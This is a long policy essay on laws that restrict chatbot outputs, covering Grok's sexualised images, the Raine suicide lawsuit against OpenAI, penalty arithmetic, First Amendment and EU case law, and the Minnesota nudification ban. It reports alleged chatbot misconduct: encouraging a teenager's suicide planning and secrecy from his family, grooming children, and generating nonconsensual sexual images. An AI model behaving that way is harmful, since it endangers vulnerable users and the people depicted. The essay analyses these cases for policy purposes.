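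Before the episode, the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its platform, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe needs new rules or stronger enforcement of existing ones. Supporters of the new ban can reply that the duty to assess risks let X choose which risks to examine, whereas the ban specifies which images are forbidden. But the ban, like the Act, will be weak if regulators do not enforce it.

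### Competition and the Raine allegations

A company that restrains its chatbot may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose two rivals each earn €100 million a year, and some users prefer a chatbot that flatters them and never ends a conversation. If one company removes these features alone, it loses €15 million in sales to the other. If both remove them, neither gains on the other and both avoid scandals. Each might prefer that outcome, but neither can safely go first. A mandate solves the problem by binding both at once, provided it also covers any third company users might switch to.

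The surge in Grok images shows why a company might be tempted to go without safety constraints. On 6 January, while the images were spreading, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, although he did not mention the images.

Supporters' second example is the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. Alex Bores, the New York bill's Assembly sponsor, cited his death as the kind the law should prevent. Raine's parents sued OpenAI that August and amended their claim in October. The account below is theirs, and OpenAI disputes it.

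According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. His parents allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected the danger. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, yet the conversations continued.

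The amended complaint blames two changes to the written guidelines that OpenAI uses to shape ChatGPT's behaviour:

- Until May 2024, the guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. On 8 May, five days before releasing its GPT-4o model, OpenAI told it instead to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. It was still not to encourage self-harm.
- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of "disallowed content" and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations".

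The parents say that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged, and that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. They also allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the new claims change the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

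OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that Raine had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

OpenAI published its guidelines, so anyone can check how the wording changed. Its motive and the cause of the death are much harder to establish. The company may have had a good reason for the change, since a flat refusal can leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to. Whatever its reason, it could rewrite a rule about suicide without anyone's permission. A mandate would let it choose how to respond to a suicidal child but forbid it to help the child plan a death.

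Officials first asked companies to act voluntarily. According to the State of Connecticut, attorneys general from many states called on chatbot companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, attorneys general described chatbots grooming children, supporting suicide and proposing that children keep secrets from their parents. New York's legislators introduced their bill that January.

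### Why removal comes too late

Most law on harmful online content relies on platforms taking it down after someone finds it and complains. That works poorly for images that a machine can produce in seconds. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the average at 190 images a minute over 11 days. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. At Grok's rate, users could make about 550,000 more sexualised images in that time.

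Removal is also incomplete. Engadget reported that on 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and that people could open some of the removed ones through a direct link. Anyone who had saved a copy could post it elsewhere. In Grok's private app, the victim might never learn that a picture existed, so nobody would complain.

When a chatbot harms a suicidal child, there may be no content to take down, because the harm happens in the conversation itself. A court can award the parents damages only afterwards. Tech Justice Law (2026), announcing new suits against OpenAI, quotes a bereaved parent who wrote that because OpenAI was allowed to talk to a child, "I can no longer talk to mine." KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still fighting such suits in San Francisco in December 2026.

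A filter that acts before a picture exists will sometimes block a lawful one, because it usually has less information than a moderator, who can look at the finished picture and ask whether the person in it consented.

### Safety built into other products

Supporters also argue that chatbots should have to meet safety requirements, as other dangerous products do. US standards have required carmakers to fit seat belts in new cars since 1968, and a carmaker cannot meet that duty by offering help after a crash instead. The Raines' lawyers take a similar view of ChatGPT in their lawsuit, which alleges that its design is defective.

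Medicine bottles offer a closer parallel. Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, US regulators require many medicines to come in child-resistant packaging that passes tests with young children and older adults. At least 80 percent of the children must fail to open an ordinary package, even after watching a demonstration, and at least 90 percent of the older adults must succeed. The law allows for some failures to keep children out, and it limits how much trouble a manufacturer can cause legitimate users. China's chatbot tests similarly require a model to refuse most dangerous questions and answer most harmless ones.

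AI safety constraints differ from child-resistant bottle caps in two ways. A toddler who gets a bottle open doesn't spread the method, but a person who finds a jailbreak can share it with thousands of others, so a chatbot that passes its test may be easy to defeat a month later. Also, those who oppose mandates on free-expression grounds object mainly that the constraints restrict what people can say or read, which a bottle cap does not do.

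### How large a penalty has to be

A mandate changes a company's behaviour only if breaking it is a bad bargain. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. He treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. Applied to a company that cares only about its average profit, the rule is:

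**probability of punishment × penalty > what the company saves by not complying**

If the left side is larger, the company does better to comply.

The hypothetical company described earlier faces a maximum fine of €140 million under the EU ban. Suppose adequate safeguards would cost it €20 million. If it has a 10 percent chance of receiving the full fine, its expected fine is €14 million, so it saves €6 million on average by breaking the law. Compliance is cheaper only if the chance of the full fine exceeds 20 ÷ 140, or about 14 percent.

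The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Situation | Fine | Saving from not complying | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine | €140 million | €20 million | More than 14% |
| Regulator imposes a quarter of the maximum | €35 million | €20 million | More than 57% |
| Safeguards also drive away €10 million of business | €140 million | €30 million | More than 21% |
| Start-up with sales of €2 million | €140,000 | €200,000 | No chance is high enough |

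In the third row, a company that expects to lose users to a less restrained rival saves more by not complying, so the state needs a higher penalty or better detection to deter it. In the last row, the start-up would pay less in fines than for safeguards, even if it were certain to be punished. The threat of losing its product matters more to such a company than the fine.

If safeguards cost a company $20 million and the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the total penalty must exceed $200 million to make skipping them more expensive than installing them. At New York's $25,000 per violation, that would take more than 8,000 violations, which a popular chatbot might reach only if courts count every forbidden answer separately.

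Becker's reasoning also suggests that a duty of reasonable safeguards can deter better than a stricter duty of result. Safeguards are imperfect, so a company that spends €20 million on them may still produce some forbidden outputs. Suppose that a careless company has a 20 percent chance of the full €140 million fine, and that good safeguards would halve that chance. Under a duty of result, the €20 million would reduce the company's expected fine from €28 million to €14 million, so spending it would lose money. Under a duty of reasonable safeguards, the same spending would put the company within the law and remove the whole €28 million, assuming that regulators judge its safeguards correctly.

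The model leaves out a lot. Companies rarely know how likely they are to be punished, some fear a ruinous fine more than its average cost suggests, and owners may care about things other than profit. But the model does explain why supporters insist on penalties in proportion to a company's size. A small fixed fine is an ordinary business expense for a company with billions in sales.

### Whether reputation and lawsuits already deter

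Companies already have reasons to avoid harming people. A scandal can drive away users and advertisers, and victims can sue. If these costs are high enough, a mandate adds only paperwork.

Grok is a hard case for the argument from **reputation**. The people in the pictures were often not Grok's customers, and the people who asked for the pictures were getting what they wanted. Use of the image feature went up as victims protested. The outcry had some effect, since X restricted the feature within two weeks. But governments were also investigating, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to reputation alone. It is suggestive, though, that X acted on the pictures everyone could see and left the private app open. In the United States, Grok kept running through mid-January with "limited government intervention", according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the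 Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

Lawsuits are a more serious threat to AI companies than they were. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, private plaintiffs brought five complaints against OpenAI and eight states brought their own. Vergnolle notes that plaintiffs have also sued over Grok, claiming that xAI failed to install "industry-standard guardrails". A large judgment could make companies more careful than any regulator has.

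But a lawsuit deters a company only if the company expects it. The Raines had sued OpenAI four months before the Grok surge, and the press covered the case widely, yet xAI still had no working safeguard to stop Grok from undressing strangers in photos. That is weak evidence, because the two harms are so different. The bigger difficulty is that when a harm has many victims, many of them may not sue. Parents who lose a child have a strong reason to sue and a chat history to show the court, but a woman whose picture is one of 1.8 million may not know it exists, may not want to draw attention to it, and may recover less than her lawyer charges. In Becker's terms, each victim who does not sue lowers the probability of punishment, so private lawsuits can leave a company paying far less than the harm it caused.

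## The free-expression case against, and how courts have ruled

In the United States, opponents of output mandates rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Many accept that the harms are real. xAI, which is suing Minnesota over its ban on nudification tools, does not contest the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*. It argues that the ban also covers many lawful pictures and that the company can be punished however hard it tries to prevent unlawful ones.

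The argument has four steps:

1. A chatbot's outputs are speech, or at least people have a right to receive them.
2. A law that names forbidden outputs is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what the speech says.
3. Courts must therefore apply strict scrutiny, so the law fails unless it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.
4. Vague terms and heavy penalties make companies block lawful speech along with the forbidden kind.

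Supporters of the free-expression case against these mandates include xAI, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, and TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. They all use favorable language about social media from Supreme Court litigation by NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies.

### Whose speech an output is

Chatbots have no constitutional rights, so a free-expression challenge has to rest on the rights of a person or company. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Minnesota, names three possibilities in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026): the company, the person who writes the prompt, and the person who reads the answer. He expects courts to settle on some combination of these, but not for quite a few years.

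In *AI + 1A*, TechFreedom lawyer Corbin Barthold (2026) begins with readers' rights, citing Supreme Court decisions that protected access to information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a rule that made Americans send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home. Barthold argues that people who have a right to read foreign propaganda also have a right to read a language model's answer, even if no human wrote it.

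In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it chooses and ranks other people's posts. Barthold argues that an AI company makes similar choices when it selects training data and trains its model to refuse some requests. His example is Google's image generator, which drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed it.

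Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached a similar conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), which bases free-speech protection on the rights of users and of the companies that create the models.

The main reply to the free-expression argument is that no person communicates anything through a chatbot's output. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a developer does not know what its model will output, so it cannot have decided to say it. The user asks the question but does not write the answer. On this view, courts should not apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict the output. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human has made an expressive choice if a company relies on a language model to determine which posts are hateful.

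Barthold answers that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings even though Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. But Pollock saw each painting before choosing to exhibit it, whereas no one at an AI company sees an answer before the user does.

The company's claim that its chatbot's answers are its own expression has other weaknesses. The posts in *Moody* had human authors, and Barthold concedes that the Court did not need its remarks on editorial choice to decide the case. A developer that makes this claim will also find it harder to tell a bereaved family that it is not responsible for those answers.

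The reader's claim is stronger because it does not depend on finding a speaker. But the cases Barthold lists support it less than they seem to, because they involved pamphlets and films made by humans. He acknowledges that the Court has sometimes treated the right to hear as only a complement to someone else's right to speak.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida was one of the first to face the question of whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, and it avoided answering. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had been talking to one of the company's chatbots, which imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

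In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that an LLM's output is speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she relied partly on Justice Barrett's question about human choice.

Two other parts of her ruling matter for output mandates. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive information, so that argument survived. She treated the app as a product only for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

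The ruling decides little. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the suit can go on. The company could have raised its defence again later, with evidence. FIRE filed a brief urging an immediate appeal, but the case settled before any appeals court ruled on the defence. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts. Conway did not hold that chatbot outputs lack protection, although people on both sides sometimes describe the case that way.

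### Words and product design

Supporters often say that a mandate regulates how a product works rather than speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes this argument, citing a federal appeals court that upheld a ban on tools for breaking digital copyright locks. That court compared the tools to lock picks, which are no more expressive when used to break into a bookstore.

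Barthold replies that books and films are products too, and that a state cannot regulate a novel as defective because it upsets people. He would let states regulate a chatbot's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, but not the words it produces, since producing words is its whole function.

Neither description fits every rule. A useful test is whether an engineer could comply without considering what any answer says. New York's law uses the term "design features" for rules that differ on this test. Its restriction on using old personal information looks fairly like a design rule, because an operator can comply by switching off all memory between sessions. The law also forbids chatbots to give minors personal opinions, and nobody can enforce that without reading the answers.

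### Content and levels of scrutiny

If outputs are speech, the next question is how closely a court will examine the law. The answer often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it as well |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content | A substantial interest, and no more than a modest excess burden on speech |
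| Ordinary review | The law regulates conduct that expresses nothing | A legitimate reason |

An output mandate usually looks content-based because it forbids outputs for what they contain. Minnesota denies that its ban on fake nudes is content-based. In its brief, the state says it cares about the harm the images do, not any idea in them, since the ban treats a politician and a pop star alike. It adds that the Supreme Court has not regarded nudity as inherently expressive.

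That is probably the weakest part of Minnesota's case. To tell whether someone broke the law, an official has to look at the picture and see which body parts it shows. The brief cites decisions on nude dancing, but those concerned the crime and disorder around clubs, whereas Minnesota objects to the picture itself.

Strict scrutiny is hard to survive but does not defeat every law. New York's law forbids operators to provide a 15-year-old with a chatbot that gives personal opinions, even on whether a novel is any good. A librarian may still give such an opinion, and a website or the novel's cover may carry one. The state has a compelling interest in protecting children from dangerous attachments to machines. A company would argue that a reminder that the chatbot is not human, a time limit or parental controls would serve that interest while restricting less speech. New York would have to show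 that these alternatives are less effective.

Barthold accepts that a state could impose some narrower rules, such as prohibiting a chatbot from falsely claiming to hold a professional licence or from telling people they need not see a doctor. The GUARD Act's rule against posing as a licensed professional is of this kind.

### Speech without protection

The First Amendment gives little or no protection to some categories of speech, including obscenity, true threats, defamation and sexual images of real children. Minnesota argues that its ban applies mostly to such material and to sexual images shared without consent.

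The categories are narrower than they sound. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child, because the older exception rested on the abuse of actual children. It did not extend this reasoning to pictures altered to show an identifiable child. In 2014, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld the conviction of a man who had put a real girl's face on an adult's body in a pornographic image. The court treated the picture as speech but found that the law passed strict scrutiny as applied to him.

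In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images because the law survived strict scrutiny. Minnesota's brief is therefore wrong to cite the case as showing that "revenge porn" is unprotected. The law punished only people who shared images intentionally and who knew, or should have known, that the person shown had not consented. It also had exceptions for purposes such as medicine and news. The state's new ban on nudification tools has none of these limits.

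A few words can also determine whether a law on suicide-related speech is upheld. In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. It held that the state could not punish him for "encouraging" or "advising" suicide, but could punish "assisting" it, which may include words that tell someone how. New York forbids chatbots to endorse, promote or facilitate suicide when talking to minors. By the same reasoning, "facilitate" is the most likely of the three verbs to survive a challenge and "endorse" the least likely, unless a court lets the state restrict more speech because the listeners are children.

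### Minors' rights

Courts allow special rules for children, but fewer than many legislators assume. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court said that a state has no general power to keep children from ideas it considers unsuitable, even if the medium is interactive. Barthold quotes Judge Richard Posner, who argued that people who may vote at 18 need access to uncensored ideas before then.

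Supporters can cite a more recent decision, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny and let Texas require pornographic websites to verify users' ages. Barthold says the decision covers only sexual material that is obscene for minors. On that reading, it would help New York defend its ban on graphic sex scenes but not its bans on opinions and flattery.

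New York's best response would be to distinguish *Brown* on the facts. A video game follows material that its makers wrote, whereas a companion chatbot adapts to one child over weeks and may discourage that child from confiding in anyone else. California lost partly because its studies did not show that violent games caused children to behave aggressively. New York would need evidence that the forbidden features cause harm and that removing them reduces it, which surveys of how many teenagers use chatbots would not provide.

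Adults also have a free-expression claim. In New York, an adult who wants a chatbot's opinion of a novel will have to pass an age check first. Under existing doctrine, a content-based burden on fully protected speech receives the same strict scrutiny as a ban, even if the state calls the burden small.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The free-expression argument has had its most direct test in Minnesota. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* (HF 1606) bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means creating a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original did not. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

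The law has no exception for consent and applies whether or not the company knew about the image or tried to prevent it. It therefore comes close to imposing a duty of result. The law exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, such as conventional photo editors.

The definition of "intimate part" comes from another Minnesota statute and covers more than nudity. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. A shop's website might let customers upload a photograph to see themselves in swimming shorts. If a customer wears jeans in the photograph, the new picture may show an inner thigh that the original did not. Minnesota says in its brief that the ban applies when a tool shows a fully clothed person in a Speedo. The shop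 could therefore owe half a million dollars for a picture the customer requested. The EU's ban would not cover it.

xAI raises similar examples. They include a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, consensual images, and pictures that people make of themselves. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," its lawyer Robert Dunn told the court, as Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports.

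Minnesota answers that adults who want a nude picture of themselves can use a camera, and that satirists can use Photoshop. It also says the ban exempts parody, because it covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. That last point is doubtful, because viewers can tell from the setting that a picture of a politician in a boxing ring is a joke and still think the bare chest looks real.

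### How penalties discourage lawful speech

Lawyers say a law "chills" speech when people stay silent about lawful things for fear of punishment. The leading precedent is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book, without having to prove that he knew what was in it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, reasoning that a bookseller liable for every page will sell only books he has inspected, so the public loses access to lawful books as well.

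An AI company is in a similar position under HF 1606. It might earn 10 cents per photo edit and face the maximum penalty for every forbidden image. If its filter let through one such image per 100,000 edits, the expected penalty would be $5 per edit, or 50 times its revenue. To break even, it could let through no more than one in five million. Few companies could be sure of meeting that limit, so the sensible choice is to stop offering the feature in Minnesota.

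Courts could impose far less than the maximum, and xAI has an interest in presenting the most alarming figures. In its complaint, xAI calculates that 100,000 prohibited images could cost a company $50 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026). The arithmetic is correct, but a company whose tool made that many prohibited images would have a large problem with its safeguards. A company with good filters and a handful of failures is a more revealing example, and Kosseff considers xAI's arguments strong partly because such a company would also be liable.

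xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users. Before the judge ruled in September, it had changed Grok's image tools in the state, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Supporters can call this a success, since those tools are what the law was aimed at. How much lawful editing disappeared with them is unknown.

A duty of reasonable safeguards would reduce the pressure but not remove it. A company that cannot tell what officials will consider reasonable, or what a word such as "flattery" covers, may still restrict more output than the law requires. Barthold objects to any general "duty of care" for chatbots for this reason, calling it a duty to censor.

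### Whether a narrower law would do

If courts apply strict scrutiny to HF 1606, much will depend on whether less restrictive alternatives would be enough. xAI points to laws against people who make or share fake nudes, and to the federal Take It Down Act. Minnesota replies, as other supporters of mandates do, that these laws act too late. According to testimony cited in the brief, more than half of victims do not know who made the image, so they have nobody to sue. xAI's own figures also help the state, since the company says it made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, when the older laws were already in force.

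This is a good answer to the claim that take-down laws are enough, but it does not explain why Minnesota included no exception for consent and no defence for companies with good safeguards. A ban with both could still stop pictures before anyone made them. Texas, for example, makes the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew that the person depicted had not consented, or failed to remove the image promptly, as Levy and Ortutay explain. Minnesota could respond that a tool cannot easily verify consent because anyone can tick a box, but that is a better reason to require strict proof of consent than to allow no exception.

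The state has a stronger procedural argument. xAI brought a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole rather than one application of it. To win, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. Minnesota says xAI has offered examples but no numbers. In court, the state cited research finding that about 95 percent of deepfakes and manipulated images are sexual and nonconsensual. But that research did not measure the images HF 1606 covers, which include swimwear and bare thighs.

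The state also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights because its interests conflict with theirs. The company says it bans users from making nudified images and has sued some who did. If a court agrees with the state, xAI may lose without any ruling on whether the law violates its users' rights.

### X.AI v. Ellison so far

Governor Tim Walz signed HF 1606 on 7 May 2026, after the House passed it 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and two days later asked for an emergency order to block it. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. He then considered a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the lawsuit.

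The US Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI on 18 August, a day before the hearing. Such a statement gives the federal government's views on a case to which it is not a party. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department did not ask Frank to grant the injunction. Its arguments were mostly about which government should regulate AI and how much, so they add little to the First Amendment case.

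Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. A company seeking one must generally show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair later. Frank reasoned that xAI would not have waited almost three months to sue if it really feared such harm. He wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

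xAI appealed the same day. Frank also declined to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. But on 2 October the Eighth Circuit did so. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). News outlets had reported no further ruling in the appeal by early December.

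The order leaves open whether the ban is constitutional. Appeals courts usually consider a party's chances of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the judges may have found xAI's arguments persuasive, but they may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay. xAI had waited far less time than a plaintiff who challenged Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. The same court refused in February to block that law because the plaintiff had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

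Most of the rulings so far concern timing, which makes them a poor guide to what states may do.

| Decision | Reason | Did the court rule on free speech? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: Florida court lets *Garcia* proceed | The company had not shown that outputs are speech | It left the question open |
| 2025: court blocks much of California's law on election deepfakes | The law violated the First Amendment | Yes |
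| February 2026: Eighth Circuit leaves Minnesota's election-deepfake law in force | The plaintiff waited 16 months | No |
| July 2026: Frank refuses an emergency order against HF 1606 | xAI's delay | No |
| September 2026: Frank refuses injunctions during the lawsuit and the appeal | Delay and lack of irreparable harm | No |
| October 2026: Eighth Circuit suspends HF 1606 during the appeal | None given | Unknown |

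The California decision is the clearest defeat for a state, but the law in that case restricted people who distributed deceptive political material. Kosseff thinks Minnesota has a better case, because fake intimate images, unlike political speech, do not receive the strongest protection.

### The European test

European law also protects the freedom to receive and impart information, under Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The main difference is that European courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate, without first classifying the law as content-based or content-neutral to decide how strictly to review it.

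For EU legislation, the test comes from Article 52 of the Charter. A court asks:

- whether the law sets out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids;
- whether it leaves the essence of the right intact;
- whether it pursues a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights;
- whether it is suited to achieving that aim;
- whether a milder measure would work as well;
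- whether the benefit justifies the burden on expression.

In recital 14 of Regulation 2026/1744, EU legislators accept that their bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material interfere with freedom of expression, but they call the interference justified. Their case is good on most points. The ban on deepfakes of adults has an exception for consent and exempts general-purpose providers whose safeguards are adequate. The adequacy standard is harder to justify because the Commission's guidelines on it are still a draft.

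In the United States, the privacy of the woman in the photograph counts as a state interest, which the state must use to justify its law. In Europe, she has her own rights to dignity and private life, and a court weighs them against the rights of the provider and its users. That makes a mandate easier to defend in Europe, but a court could still reject it. HF 1606 could face difficulty there too, since the EU's own ban shows that a milder measure is available.

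The closest precedent is an EU copyright law that requires large video and social platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. In practice, this often means using automatic filters. Poland challenged the rule, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld it. The Court accepted that such filtering restricts expression but found that the legislation contained enough protection for lawful uploads. It warned that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

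The same reasoning would count against an AI provider or regulator that treated blocking every picture of a person in a swimsuit as the only safe way to comply. A company fined under the new ban can raise the point in court. A national court that doubts the ban's validity cannot strike it down and must refer the question to the Court of Justice.

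## The case for liability, audits or pre-release testing instead

Some critics of output mandates agree that chatbots cause harm and that the state should act, but they object to regulating through a list of forbidden outputs. A legislature writes the list once, while companies change their models every few months, and fines for listed outputs do nothing about harms that nobody thought to list. These critics would rather make companies pay for the injuries they cause, submit their safety work to auditors, or test models before releasing them.

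Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put part of this view into a draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would have Congress declare that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a fast-changing technology.

### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell used four factors to determine when liability works better and when regulation does. Liability makes a company pay after an accident, while regulation requires precautions beforehand, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Output mandates are a form of regulation, since a company can break one without injuring anybody.

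| Factor | Liability works better when | Regulation works better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the state | The state knows as much as the company, or more |
| Ability to pay | The company could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the company's assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can identify the company and prove their case | Many victims never sue |
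| Administrative costs | Accidents are rare, so courts hear few cases | Accidents are common and compliance is easy to check |

The critics' strongest argument is that companies have more **knowledge** than legislators about how to prevent harm. A company that must pay for injuries has a reason to look for the best precaution, and it has chat logs and test results that legislators lack. Only OpenAI, for example, can easily see whether a friendlier version of ChatGPT keeps lonely users online for longer. This is a reason to oppose New York's detailed rules on flattery and opinions. The argument is weaker against a ban on fake nudes, because nobody has to understand a model to decide that it should not make fake nudes of strangers. The state can forbid the result and leave the engineering to the company, as the EU does.

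### Ability to pay and the Character.AI bankruptcy

Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a chatbot company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and safeguards costing $2 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the safeguards are well worth their cost. But if the company has only $32 million, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is then $320,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping the safeguards.

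The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a companion service, shows that the problem is real. Megan Garcia sued the company over her son's death, and Kentucky sued it in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes as the first state chatbot-harm case. In October the company, once valued at over $1 billion, announced bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's sale announcement. Secured lenders are paid first, and victims with unpaid claims generally have to share what is left with other creditors.

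The bankruptcy does not prove that lawsuits ruined the company, since start-ups fail for many reasons. If the lawsuits did contribute, other companies have seen that harming children can put a company out of business. But the company says the chatbot will keep running under its new owner.

Fines for harmful outputs have the same limit, since a company with $32 million cannot pay a $500 million fine either. Regulation helps mainly because the state can act before the harm and so can use a smaller penalty. In the example, a $5 million fine for lacking safeguards, with a 50 percent chance of detection, would cost the company $2.5 million on average, which is more than the safeguards cost. The company could also pay the full fine.

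OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI had, but *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, argued that bankruptcy was "now in the picture" for OpenAI too. That is speculative, since no court has ruled on what OpenAI owes the states.

### Escaping suit

Victims of fake nudes often do not sue, for the reasons the Grok episode suggests. Bereaved families are more likely to sue, but they have to prove what caused the death, and suicide usually has several causes.

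Open-weight models add another obstacle. If a stranger makes a fake nude with a downloaded model, the victim may not know which model it was or whether someone had altered it. Under Ball's draft, courts would consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control", meaning the ability and legal authority to manage the system in the situation that caused the harm. The person running a downloaded model usually has that control. This seems fair to a developer who can no longer change the model, but it may leave the victim with nobody worth suing.

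### Administrative costs

Liability can be much cheaper to run. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives the example of a restaurant that can install sprinklers for $2,000. The sprinklers would cut the long-term risk of a fire that does $100,000 of harm from 4 percent to 1 percent. The restaurant should install them, because they would prevent $3,000 of expected harm, which is more than they cost.

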